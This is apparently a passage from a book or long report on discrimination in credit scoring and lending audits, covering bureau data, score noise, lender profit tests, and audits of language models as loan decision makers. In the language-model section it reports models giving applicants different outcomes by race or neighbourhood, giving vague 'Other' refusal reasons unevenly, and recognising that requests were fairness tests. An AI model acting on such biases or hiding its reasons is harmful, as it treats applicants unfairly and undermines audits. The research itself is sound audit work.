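American credit bureaus keep files on most adults throughout their working lives, whereas a platform's records cover people only while they use the site. Credit records can therefore show when a gap between groups opens and whether it closes. But the files do not include race or income, so researchers have often had to guess people's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

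*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census forms and federal tax returns. The census forms recorded each person's self-reported race. The tax returns showed each person's income and which parents had claimed them as a dependant, so the researchers could also look up family income during the person's teens. The credit files came from one bureau, at four-year intervals from 2004 to 2020, and included each person's VantageScore 4.0. This score, a competitor to FICO, uses the same 300 to 850 scale and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years.

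| Group | Average score in 2020 | Share of 30-year-olds with a payment 90 days late in the past four years |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 740 | 20% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 630 | 62% |

The gap between the median scores was wider than the gap between the averages. The median was 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans. Lenders usually call a score above 660 prime and a score of 600 or less subprime, so the typical white American qualifies for ordinary credit, while the typical Black American scores just above the subprime cutoff.

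Family income accounts for little of the racial gap. Among people whose parents had the same income rank, Black people scored about 75 points lower than white people. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income averaged about the same score as white people whose parents were at the 25th. Asian people with parents at the 25th percentile averaged 732, higher than white people with parents at that rank. Bakker and colleagues attribute this difference to immigrants and their children, since Asian and white people with American-born mothers scored about the same.

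Men and women had nearly identical average scores, even when young and within each race and income group. This doesn't show whether the scores treat women fairly, because two groups can have the same average score but different risks. The online lender whose loans Coots and colleagues audited rated women as safer than men but still overestimated women's risk.

Gaps in credit scores open early. In 2020, Black 25-year-olds scored 95 points below white 25-year-olds, and at age 60 the difference was 92. Those figures compare different generations at one date, but the researchers also followed the same people over time, sorting those aged 23 to 30 into fifths by their 2008 scores. The second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart in 2008 and still 122 points apart twelve years later.

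### Phone bills and other early debts

Missing files cannot explain much of this. By age 30, 91 percent of Americans had a credit file, including 94 percent of Black people and 93 percent of people from the poorest fifth of families. Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts on file, and white 30-year-olds had 11.

To find out what did explain the gap, Bakker and colleagues reweighted the Black people in their data so that their files resembled those of white people in one respect after another. The Black-white gap among people in their twenties was 88 points in 2008. Some parents add a child to their own credit card, which gives the child a ready-made credit history, and matching the two groups on this removed 12 percent of the gap. Matching them on the timing and type of their first account removed another 1 percent, and matching them on late payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies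 removed a further 65 percent. The gap by parents' income broke down similarly.

Few people in their twenties have a mortgage, and the most common serious debts at that age were unpaid household bills sent to debt collectors, mainly for phone, television, electricity or gas. More than 36 percent of Black 30-year-olds had a recent non-medical debt of this kind, and those with utility debt owed an average of $984. Medical bills came next, at 24 percent, followed by credit cards (15 percent), student loans (14 percent) and car loans (10 percent). A late payment stays on a credit report for seven years, so a phone bill that someone leaves unpaid at 23 can raise the price of a car loan at 29.

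Phone and electricity companies offer everyone much the same terms, whereas a prejudiced loan officer could charge Black customers more for a car loan and push some of them into default. Bakker and colleagues conclude that unequal loan terms probably explain little of the gap.

Credit bureau records depend on which debts companies report. If phone companies sent unpaid bills to collectors sooner in some districts than in others, people in those districts would look less reliable even if they paid their bills just as well. Research on people who moved house counts against this explanation for differences between districts, since it found that where adults live makes little difference to whether they fall behind on payments.

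### How much income and wealth explain

Differences in household income appear to account for only about 15 percent of the gap between white and Black people in serious late payments. Bakker and colleagues ranked everyone by household income from 0 to 100 and found that each extra point of rank went with a 0.35-percentage-point lower chance of a serious late payment. In 2004–2008, when the people they studied were mostly in their twenties, white people ranked about 16 points higher on average than Black people. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 5.5 percentage points in late payments, compared with the actual gap of 37.

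More detail on income raised the share explained only slightly, to 19 percent. The researchers divided each year's incomes into tenths and compared people with the same sequence of tenths over five years, which allows for 100,000 sequences. Among people whose income had stayed steady from year to year, the gap was still 36 points.

Wealth explained more of the gaps. For about 7,200 people, the researchers could add data from a government survey of savings, property and debts. Income and wealth together accounted for 33 percent of the Black-white gap and 45 percent of the gap by parents' income. Some of these people still lived with their parents, so the survey had recorded the parents' wealth as theirs. Excluding them lowered the shares to 30 and 33 percent. Overall, the researchers estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps by race, family income and hometown.

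They say "at most" because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them pay on time, such as more education, and a simple comparison attributes some of the effect of those advantages to income. This reasoning is sound if the data measure income and wealth well. Tax returns measure a year's income well but don't show a month without pay. A survey of household wealth is bound to contain errors, which would make wealth look less important than it is, so the upper limit on the effect of wealth is less certain than the limit for income.

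Among the 232,000 people with incomes consistently above $100,000, the Black-white gap in late payments was 22 points, which is smaller than in the population as a whole but still large. The gap was 37 points among people with incomes above $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, but this figure is less reliable because that group had only 4,100 members.

### Parents, hometowns and friends

Parents' credit scores explain more of the gaps in late payments than people's own incomes do. Parents' scores alone account for 37 percent of the Black-white gap and 47 percent of the gap by parents' income. Parents with high scores differ from other parents in many ways, so this does not show that the scores themselves matter, but it does suggest that something in childhood affects later repayment.

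Bakker and colleagues tested one such influence, the place where people grew up, by studying more than five million people whose parents had moved between counties once. Families who move to a place where most people pay their bills may differ from families who move elsewhere, so the researchers compared children who made the same kind of move at different ages. If the place itself matters, a child who arrives at 3 should end up more like the locals than one who arrives at 15.

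Each year of childhood spent in a county where late payments were 1 percentage point rarer lowered a child's own chance of falling behind on payments as an adult by 0.02 points. Over a whole childhood, this adds up to about half of the difference between places. White people from poorer families had a 64 percent chance of a serious late payment if they grew up in Indianapolis and a 33 percent chance if they grew up in Brooklyn. As a rough illustration, spending all of childhood in Brooklyn instead of Indianapolis would lower the 64 percent chance to about 48 percent.

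Two checks support the result. If parents moved before a child was born, the effect was the same however long before the birth they moved, and moves after the child was about 25 had no effect. Within families, a younger child who spent more years in the new place paid more reliably than an older sibling, in proportion to their age gap. Income explained little of the effect, and growing up in a county with few late payments helped even people who went on to earn little.

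Place may also explain part of the racial gap. White people from Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, repay at similar rates, but Black people from Norfolk repay at a rate 32 points higher than Black people from DuPage. Black children who moved to a county came to repay more like its Black residents than its white ones. Part of a county's effect therefore differs by race, and a county that is good for white children may do much less for Black children.

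The reason place matters is less clear. Of the county characteristics Bakker and colleagues compared, the share of poorer children's friends who came from better-off families best predicted repayment, with a correlation of 0.66. Counties with many such friendships also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the friendships themselves help people repay their debts.

A survey supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. The researchers asked about 700 Black and white Americans aged 22 to 30 about missed payments and about money they gave to or could borrow from friends and family. Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment. Adjusting for how much respondents gave and could borrow cut the gap to 8 points, and adjusting for how often others had asked them for help cut it to about 2. Yet the number of requests predicted missed payments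 better than the amount of money given, which suggests that the requests may be a symptom of being short of money, since people who are short of money tend to have friends who are too. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, with more education and income than average.

A lender who scored applicants by their friends would therefore mark down people who grew up where nobody had better-off friends to make.

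Bakker and colleagues also suggest that children learn habits of handling money from the people around them. Car loans and late payments on them are unusually common in North Texas, and people who spent more of their childhood there were more likely to fall behind on car loans in particular. The researchers hypothesize that such habits may be a response to local banks failing or never opening. For example, the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people after the Civil War, may have affected how families dealt with banks for generations. General financial knowledge, by contrast, explained almost none of the gap in their data.

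### Two tests that point in opposite directions

Credit scores could be unfair even if late payments are the main cause of low scores. Bakker and colleagues tested the scores in two ways.

The first test measured what share of people born between 1978 and 1985 who had a credit score of 650 in 2016 fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years. If the score were calibrated, that share would be the same for every group. It was 61 percent for Black people, 52 percent for Hispanic people, 47 percent for white people and 39 percent for Asian people. It was 54 percent for people from the poorest fifth of families and 43 percent for those from the richest fifth.

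So the score understates the risk of lending to Black borrowers and people from poor families, relative to others with the same score. Adding race as a predictor would widen the Black-white gap from about 100 points to about 130. As in the earlier postcode example, the permitted inputs capture only part of the difference in risk between the groups.

The leniency was greatest among people in their early twenties, whose scores did not yet fully reflect their missed payments. It shrank by age 30 and then stayed about the same. The Federal Reserve found a similar pattern in files from 2003. VantageScore, the company behind the score, found no such pattern, but it had guessed race from ZIP codes. When Bakker and colleagues did the same, the pattern largely disappeared from their data too.

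A lender should still be careful about applying these percentages to its own loans, because they include late payments on any account, even a phone bill, and someone who misses a phone bill may keep paying the mortgage.

The second test groups people by whether they later fell seriously behind on payments, then compares their earlier scores. Among people who had no serious late payment between 2016 and 2020, the average 2016 score was 735 for white people and 660 for Black people, a difference of 75 points. Among people who did fall behind, the difference was 39 points. By this test, the score is too harsh on Black borrowers, because they started with lower scores than white borrowers who proved just as reliable.

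Much of the 75-point gap probably reflects payments that people missed before 2016, since someone who fell behind at 24 and paid everything from 30 onwards still had the old debts on file. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports figures from a 2025 version of the study for people with no late payments before or after the date of their score. Among them, Black 25-year-olds still scored over 30 points lower than white 25-year-olds, and the gap more than halved by middle age. Missed payments can't explain this gap, so it has to come from other inputs, such as how much of their credit limits people use or how long they have had accounts.

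The same score can produce both results. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when two groups default at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score must give the groups different average scores among reliable payers, among defaulters, or both. The actual score rates Black borrowers higher than a calibrated score would, yet it still leaves gaps of 75 points among those who paid and 39 among those who fell behind. Calibrating it by race would probably widen both gaps.

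### Why scores work less well for some groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group, which neither of these tests does. They used the credit files of 50 million people, matched to marketing data on income and to names and addresses from which they estimated race. They focused on mortgage applicants, and the score they used was an earlier version of VantageScore.

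Lenders never see how a refused applicant would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how applicants repaid other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the following two years. They had checked that, among approved applicants, repayment of these debts was a good guide to who would default on a mortgage.

The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who did not default had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who later did. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect score 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7 percent lower. The score therefore ranks the wrong person higher in about 14 of every 100 such pairs of non-minority applicants and about 20 of every 100 such pairs of minority applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants, the AUC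 was 9 percent lower than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring model caused the difference in accuracy between groups. A model fitted to all borrowers might suit the majority best, and the law stops lenders from fitting a separate model for each race. That restriction did not apply to the researchers, who built their own models from the files of about 365,000 applicants. They used logistic regression and two machine-learning methods that can find more complicated patterns in up to 219 variables. They also fitted separate models for each group and tried weighting the groups equally in a single model. None of this noticeably narrowed the difference in accuracy. The separate models used much the same variables in much the same way, which also suggests that little of the weight on those variables comes from their acting as proxies for race.

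The number of accounts, serious past defaults and the mix of loan types in people's credit files explained about half of the difference in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default on file, which makes later behaviour harder to predict. This is consistent with the finding that Black and white 30-year-olds have nearly the same number of accounts on average, because an average can hide a larger share of people with very few accounts.

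The other half of the difference was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus do not collect, did not help. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable earnings, so their first default is harder for anyone to predict. They have some evidence for this but cannot rule out that another source of data, such as bank account records, would help.

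Machine learning may still help somewhat. Economists compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. It also improved their position relative to other borrowers. However, a model's predictions for these groups can improve and still be less accurate than its predictions for everyone else.

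### What equal accuracy would change

It is hard to tell from a 7 percent difference in AUC how many people lose a loan because of it. To estimate the number, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who sees a credit score and some other information, both imperfect, and approves any applicant whose estimated risk is low enough.

The model requires an estimate of how risky borderline applicants are, meaning the last few a lender approves. If they are much riskier than the average approved applicant, the lender must be able to tell good risks from bad ones. To identify borderline applicants, the researchers used the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which examiners check every two or five years, depending on a bank's size, whether it lends enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an exam, and the extra loans go to borderline applicants. If a bank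 makes 10 extra loans and 3 default, the default rate among borderline applicants is 30 percent.

In these data, the default rate was 6.9 percent for borderline minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers who barely qualified for a loan should have defaulted less often than the others. They did not, so this test shows no sign of prejudice in the lending decisions.

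According to the model, the random error in the score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. Giving minority applicants a score as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the gain would come from approving people whom lenders would have accepted had they known their true risk.

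For the poorest quarter of applicants, the same change would raise approvals by only 0.8 points. A more precise score would identify good risks whom lenders now refuse, but also bad risks whom they now accept.

These modeled figures assume a precision that lenders may not be able to reach. If about half of the difference in accuracy comes from the make-up of credit files and much of the rest from unstable earnings, better data would deliver only part of the 8 points. The estimates also cover people refinancing an existing mortgage, and first-time buyers may differ.

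Blattner and Nelson also found that if lenders relied on the credit score alone, mistaken refusals would become more unequal between groups. Mortgage lenders also look at other information, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the home, which partly makes up for the score's weakness. This complicates the case for scores as a remedy for human judgement, since the additional information helps the applicants for whom the score works worst.

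Blattner and Nelson use the term "credit score hysteresis" for the way refusals leave people with thin files, which then lead to further refusals.

### Lenient to the group and harsh on its good payers

Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate the risk of Black borrowers, and Blattner and Nelson found that noisy scores keep creditworthy minority applicants from getting credit. Both can be true because scores can understate a group's average risk while noise gives its safer and riskier members the same score.

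Suppose a score marks 1,000 people in each of two groups as safe or risky, and a lender refuses everyone marked risky.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked safe | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, default | 64 (8%) | 60 (15%) |
| Marked risky | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, default | 90 (45%) | 330 (55%) |
| Would repay | 846 | 610 |
| Would repay but marked risky | 110 (13%) | 270 (44%) |

The score is too lenient towards group B, whose members default more often than group A's whether they are rated safe or risky. It also leads the lender to refuse 44 percent of B's good payers but only 13 percent of A's.

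Suppose the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent and learns about the leniency. Because group B's safe borrowers default at 15 percent, the lender stops lending to the group and refuses all 610 of its good payers. If more detailed credit files instead let the lender mark 600 of B's members as safe with a default rate of 8 percent, as in group A, it would approve 50 percent more people in B than it originally did and refuse only 58 good payers.

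Noise alone can also make a score look lenient toward a group. Suppose a score equals a person's true creditworthiness plus random error, with a reliability of 0.8 in both groups. In a group with a mean of 719, people who score 650 have a true average of 0.2 × 719 + 0.8 × 650, or about 664. In a group with a mean of 621, the true average is about 644. People in the second group who score 650 are therefore worse risks than their scores suggest, even though nobody adjusted the score in their favour. Blattner and Nelson show this with simulations and warn against reading every such difference as bias. Bakker and colleagues report that Blattner and Nelson found no sign of miscalibration among mortgage applicants in a later version of their work.

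Which of these findings counts as discrimination depends on the definition. If equal scores should mean equal risk, the scores favour Black borrowers over white and Asian ones. The 75-point gap among borrowers with no later defaults and the mistaken refusals count as discrimination under a different standard, that people who repay should be treated alike whatever their race.

On the measure that Bohren and colleagues use, the amount of systemic discrimination depends on which people are compared. Comparing all Black and white people gives the full 98-point difference between their average credit scores, while comparing only those whose parents had equal incomes gives 75 points. Treating either figure as systemic discrimination assumes that the groups would have the same scores if nobody had discriminated against them or their families, which credit records cannot show.

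A disparate impact claim could start from the gap in approvals, and it would probably depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that better data in credit files is more likely to provide one than a better scoring formula.

The pattern is similar for people from poor families, whom the law mostly does not protect. Among people with no serious late payment from 2016 to 2020, those from the poorest fifth of families began the period with credit scores 41 points lower than those from the richest fifth.

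## Audits of the models lenders use

Few lenders base their decisions on a bureau score alone. Many combine it in their own model with facts such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. Lenders seldom let outsiders see these models, so auditors have to judge them mainly by how the loans turn out.

### Why default rates mislead

An auditor can compare how often borrowers from each group default, but a higher default rate in one group doesn't prove that the lender held that group to a lower standard. The rates can differ even if the lender judges every applicant's risk perfectly and applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent, and 100 people from each of two groups apply.

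| Risk of default | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80 | 20 |
| 7% | 0 | 60 |
| 9% | 20 | 20 |

The lender accepts all 200. 4.2 percent of A's borrowers default and 6.6 percent of B's do, although the lender applied one accurate rule to everyone. Now suppose the lender dislikes group B and refuses any member whose risk is above 8 percent. It turns away 20 people from B whom it would have accepted if they were in A, and B's default rate falls to 6 percent. That is still higher than A's, so an auditor who compared default rates would conclude that the lender favours B.

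Economists call this problem inframarginality. A lender's standard affects applicants close to the cut-off, but a group's default rate also counts borrowers who clear it easily. Those borrowers' risks may differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the lender. Blattner and Nelson avoided the problem by finding borderline applicants. Where a lender sets a separate price for each borrower, an auditor can instead compare profits between groups, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed.

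Take a one-year loan on which a defaulter repays nothing. A lender that wants to earn 8 percent on average from a borrower with default risk p has to charge an interest rate r such that

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.08

A borrower with a 3 percent default risk pays 11.3 percent interest and one with a 9 percent risk pays 18.7 percent, but the lender earns 8 percent on both. Two groups with different risks are therefore equally profitable if the lender estimates their risks correctly. If it mistakes the 9 percent risk for 7 percent, it charges 16.1 percent and earns only 5.7 percent. Overestimating the 3 percent risk as 5 percent raises the interest rate to 13.7 percent and the lender's return to 10.3 percent. A group whose loans earn unusually high profits has probably paid too much for its risk.

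### What a fintech lender earned from each group

Coots and colleagues ran this test on the online platform whose model rated women as safer than men. They used 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, which the platform had approved and priced without human involvement. For each group they calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out.

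They also built a model that included estimates of each applicant's race and gender to see how the platform's decisions would change. The last two columns show the effect in percentage points.

| Group | Return on loans | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 | about 0 |
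| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 | about 0 |

The platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk and women too much, according to the profit test. Women's average rate would barely change under the fuller model, perhaps because the platform would also accept some riskier women at higher rates.

The test assumes that lenders want the same return from every loan, but this platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. That would explain the results only if Black and male borrowers were safer than the others. In fact, they repaid a smaller share of what they had borrowed, and the platform had set some of its highest return targets for their loans. Given those targets, their loans should have been slightly more profitable than the others.

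The gaps might also have arisen because men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first loan offered, and the gaps remained. This estimate required some guesswork about people who had turned down their loans.

That left errors in the risk estimates. The platform would not release its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted, slightly overestimated how often women did, and was accurate for the other groups. The platform's own model appeared to make the same errors, since among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

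Black borrowers defaulted more often than other people with similar files, and women defaulted less often. A model that gives everyone with a similar file the same estimate therefore underestimates the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimates it for women. As a result, women pay partly for the defaults of men with similar files. The researchers do not know what the files leave out, but one possibility they mention is that some groups have fewer friends and relatives who can help in an emergency.

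An ordinary accuracy check would have missed these errors. Adding race and gender to the model raised the area under the curve only from 0.665 to 0.667. It hardly improved the overall ranking of borrowers, but it corrected the average error for each group.

The profit test covers only people who got a loan. If a lender refused minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, its loans to minority borrowers would look as profitable as its other loans. Low profits on loans to Black borrowers therefore don't rule out the mistaken refusals that Blattner and Nelson attribute to noisy scores. The platform also had to guess race from people's names and addresses, which can obscure real differences, as Bakker and colleagues found with ZIP codes. It may have undercharged Black borrowers by more than the figures show. The loans also came from one lender and ran through the COVID-19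 pandemic, when government relief payments changed who could repay.

### Equal prices for men and women in Lithuania

Women also seem to overpay on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer lending platform, a website where individuals fund other people's loans. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) covers 10,893 of its loans, on which men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. Women defaulted less in almost every age group, so their higher average age (40, compared with 35 for men) does not seem to explain the difference. They also defaulted less in every income bracket, despite earning less on average.

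For 9,707 of the loans, the study compares borrowers with the same credit rating, age, loan amount and education. Men's odds of default were 37 percent higher than women's, so if a woman had a 6 percent chance of default, a comparable man would have about an 8 percent chance. Yet gender had no significant effect on the interest rate, as European law on equal treatment requires.

The study concludes that women are subsidising men but does not estimate by how much. In the one-year example above, a 6 percent risk justifies an interest rate of 14.9 percent and an 8 percent risk justifies 17.4 percent. The real difference should be smaller than those 2.5 points, because most people who default have already repaid part of the loan. The comparison also leaves out household composition, although a second earner may affect repayment. Results from other countries differ, and one study of a Chinese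 platform found no effect of gender on default.

### Machine learning and new kinds of data

Lenders who want better estimates can use more flexible models or collect more data. Machine learning can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, for example that high debt matters much more for people with unsteady incomes. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of model on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and in the paper's model of the market, differences in interest rates between groups grew.

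They considered two explanations for the change. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from combinations of inputs, or it might describe the relation between the inputs and default more precisely. They attributed the change mainly to greater precision, so removing every trace of race from the inputs would not have prevented most of it.

This does not contradict the earlier finding that a machine-learning model predicted defaults more accurately for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because a more accurate model can still leave most of a group worse off. If an old model gives everyone in a group a 10 percent risk of default, and a new one correctly gives a third of them 4 percent and the rest 13 percent, the new model is more accurate but two-thirds of the group are worse off.

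The other route is alternative data, which credit bureaus do not traditionally hold. It includes an applicant's schooling, digital footprint (such as the type of phone they use) and cash flow (the record of money entering and leaving their bank account). As with any new input, the effect on groups depends on whether it mainly lowers g, the predictive power that group membership still has, or raises d, how accurately the inputs reveal the group.

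Cash flow has a good chance of lowering g because it shows directly whether someone has money left at the end of the month. A college's name is more likely to raise d. Some colleges have mostly Black graduates and others mostly white ones, so the name can act as a proxy for race, as a postcode does. The type of phone someone has could also raise d if it mainly reveals how rich their parents are.

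Whether a given source of data helps has to be measured, and the few published audits leave the question largely open. Coots and colleagues examined a platform that already used non-traditional data, and its inputs still led to misjudgments of two groups. They did not test a model without the extra data, so their audit does not show whether that data made matters worse.

### Algorithms against loan officers

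A lending model's errors matter less if the people it replaces make bigger ones. To compare the two, researchers need borrowers who pose the same risk, and these are hard to identify because loan officers may know things that the data do not show. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using a feature of the American mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default. They charge for that risk on a fixed schedule based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same box of the schedule, any difference in their interest rates must come from something other than risk to the lender.

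Latino and Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $240 and $110 a year. Online lenders that relied on algorithms also charged minorities more, but the gap was 40 percent smaller than among lenders who met borrowers in person. The study found no discrimination in the online lenders' decisions to approve or refuse loans.

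The result became a standard argument for algorithms, but it was weaker in the published version. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that online lenders' price gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Among mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the online lenders' gaps were smaller only on those made from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans made in 2018 and 2019. The estimated cost to minority borrowers also fell, from $765 million a year to more than $450 million.

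An algorithm can charge a group more even when it estimates the group's risk correctly. The 2019 paper suggests that lenders charge more where they face little competition, or to people who seem unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm that searches for profitable prices may find such people as easily as a loan officer does. The later paper found the largest gaps in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which fits this explanation.

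For approvals, the case for replacing loan officers with programs depends on how prejudiced the officers are now. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential records that include the recommendations of the government's automated underwriting systems, which assess mortgage applications without information on race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their means, and the systems approved them less often. Risks visible in the data explained most of the gap in refusals, all but 1 to 2 percentage points, and part of the remainder came from risks the researchers could not see directly. On these figures, replacing every loan officer with a program would remove only a small part of the gap.

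*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* is less favourable to loan officers. It finds that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same officer at the same bank, though their loans cost nearly the same. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the access gap was smaller and the cost gap slightly larger. Automation may not have caused these differences, since banks that use it may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the early findings on approvals.

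A change in FHA rules allows a cleaner comparison of human and automated underwriting. Until August 2016, the FHA required a human underwriter to assess any applicant who had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of income. After that, software could approve these applicants without human review. Economists who studied the change found that lending to people with low scores rose substantially, with little change in how many fell behind on payments. Human underwriters had evidently been refusing many people who would have paid. But white and higher-income borrowers gained more than Black and lower-income borrowers, who had the least access to begin with.

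### Language models as credit scorers

The newest audits examine large language models, which were not built to predict default but may have learned associations between race and money from the huge amounts of text they were trained on. Researchers give a model written loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race, or in something that hints at it, and ask for a decision on each. Banks may never let such a model decide on its own, but they increasingly use AI tools to sort documents and assist underwriters.

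So far, small language models predict default worse than standard machine-learning models. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares three small language models with one standard model. The language models had areas under the curve between 0.61 and 0.67, and the standard model had 0.73. Combining the standard model with the best language model gave 0.70, which is worse than the standard model alone.

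Early audits for bias found large gaps. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI real mortgage applications with randomly assigned race and credit scores. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. In the study's main model, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 for those with low scores. Gaps also appeared when the only indication of race was a typically Black or white name, or a city with a larger or smaller Black population. Real Black and white borrowers in the study's data fell behind on payments at similar rates, so treating them differently would not have increased profits.

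Tests of more recent models mostly find small gaps, some of which favour Black applicants. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate a request for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. Every applicant had the same fairly sound finances, with an income of $50,000 and a credit score of 680. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones, and 14 of the 18 models favoured them. Women scored 0.53 points higher than men, and people with degrees 1.54 points higher than those without. White men without degrees scored lowest, 2.94 points behind Black women with degrees. The experiment did not test applicants with weaker finances, for whom Bowen found the largest gaps.

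*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) includes a test on weaker applicants in which each request contained little more than a man's race and credit score. Below a score of 600, the model was considerably more confident in approving Black men than white men. Above about 650, the difference nearly vanished.

Stating the applicant's race makes it obvious what the researcher is looking for, and language models can respond to that. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, therefore signalled race and gender only through names. They sent five models 40,726 requests covering lending, hiring and emergency medicine, asking for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

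When the four files were identical except for the names, the models always ranked the applicants equal. But when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when the researchers varied the quality of the files to hide the comparison, so those rankings are more informative. In them, being listed first helped an applicant about as much as the largest effect of race or gender. The lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier audit had reported in decisions about charitable aid, but the ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of that size.

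Changing an applicant's neighbourhood produced much larger gaps than changing the name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real loan applications that lenders had refused, all from mainly minority districts. They made a copy of each that moved the applicant to a mostly white district of similar income in the same metropolitan area, which gave 8,373 pairs. The request sent to the models included the district's percentage of minority residents. Three of four small models refused the originals more often than the copies. In the worst case, a version of Meta's Llama refused 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic districts in New York and 34 percent of their copies.

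These results are probably not typical of what a careful lender would see. The requests told the models who lives in a district, which a lender need not do, and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Still, the study covers the weak applicants that Chupilkin's test omits, and the gaps are in the same direction as those that Bowen and colleagues found with cities.

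The two studies differ on whether a simple instruction solves the problem. When Bowen and colleagues told their main model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. An Alibaba model's gap rose from 4.1 points to 6.8 when the request cited fair-lending law. The researchers did not use the instruction format that most of these models were trained on, which may have weakened the effect.

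Agarwal and colleagues also had each model choose reasons for its refusals from the nine standard codes that American mortgage lenders report. One model, from the French company Mistral, refused the two versions of an application at almost the same rate, so it would have passed a check of its decisions alone. But among applications refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of those from Hispanic districts in New York and only 7.7 percent of the copies. Another model cited credit history more often in minority districts, although the request contained no credit history. Across the four models, instructions to be fair made "Other" more common for minority districts. An applicant refused for too much debt can pay some of it off before reapplying, but an applicant given "Other" as the reason does not know what to correct or dispute.

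## Audits of risk scores in courts, health care and welfare

Public bodies are often as reluctant as lenders to show outsiders their models. But freedom-of-information laws have let journalists obtain scores, records of what happened afterwards and, in a few cases, the model itself.

### COMPAS and its two error counts

Many American courts use risk scores when they decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant). Defendants answered a questionnaire that did not ask about race when they arrived at the jail, and the software scored each one's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

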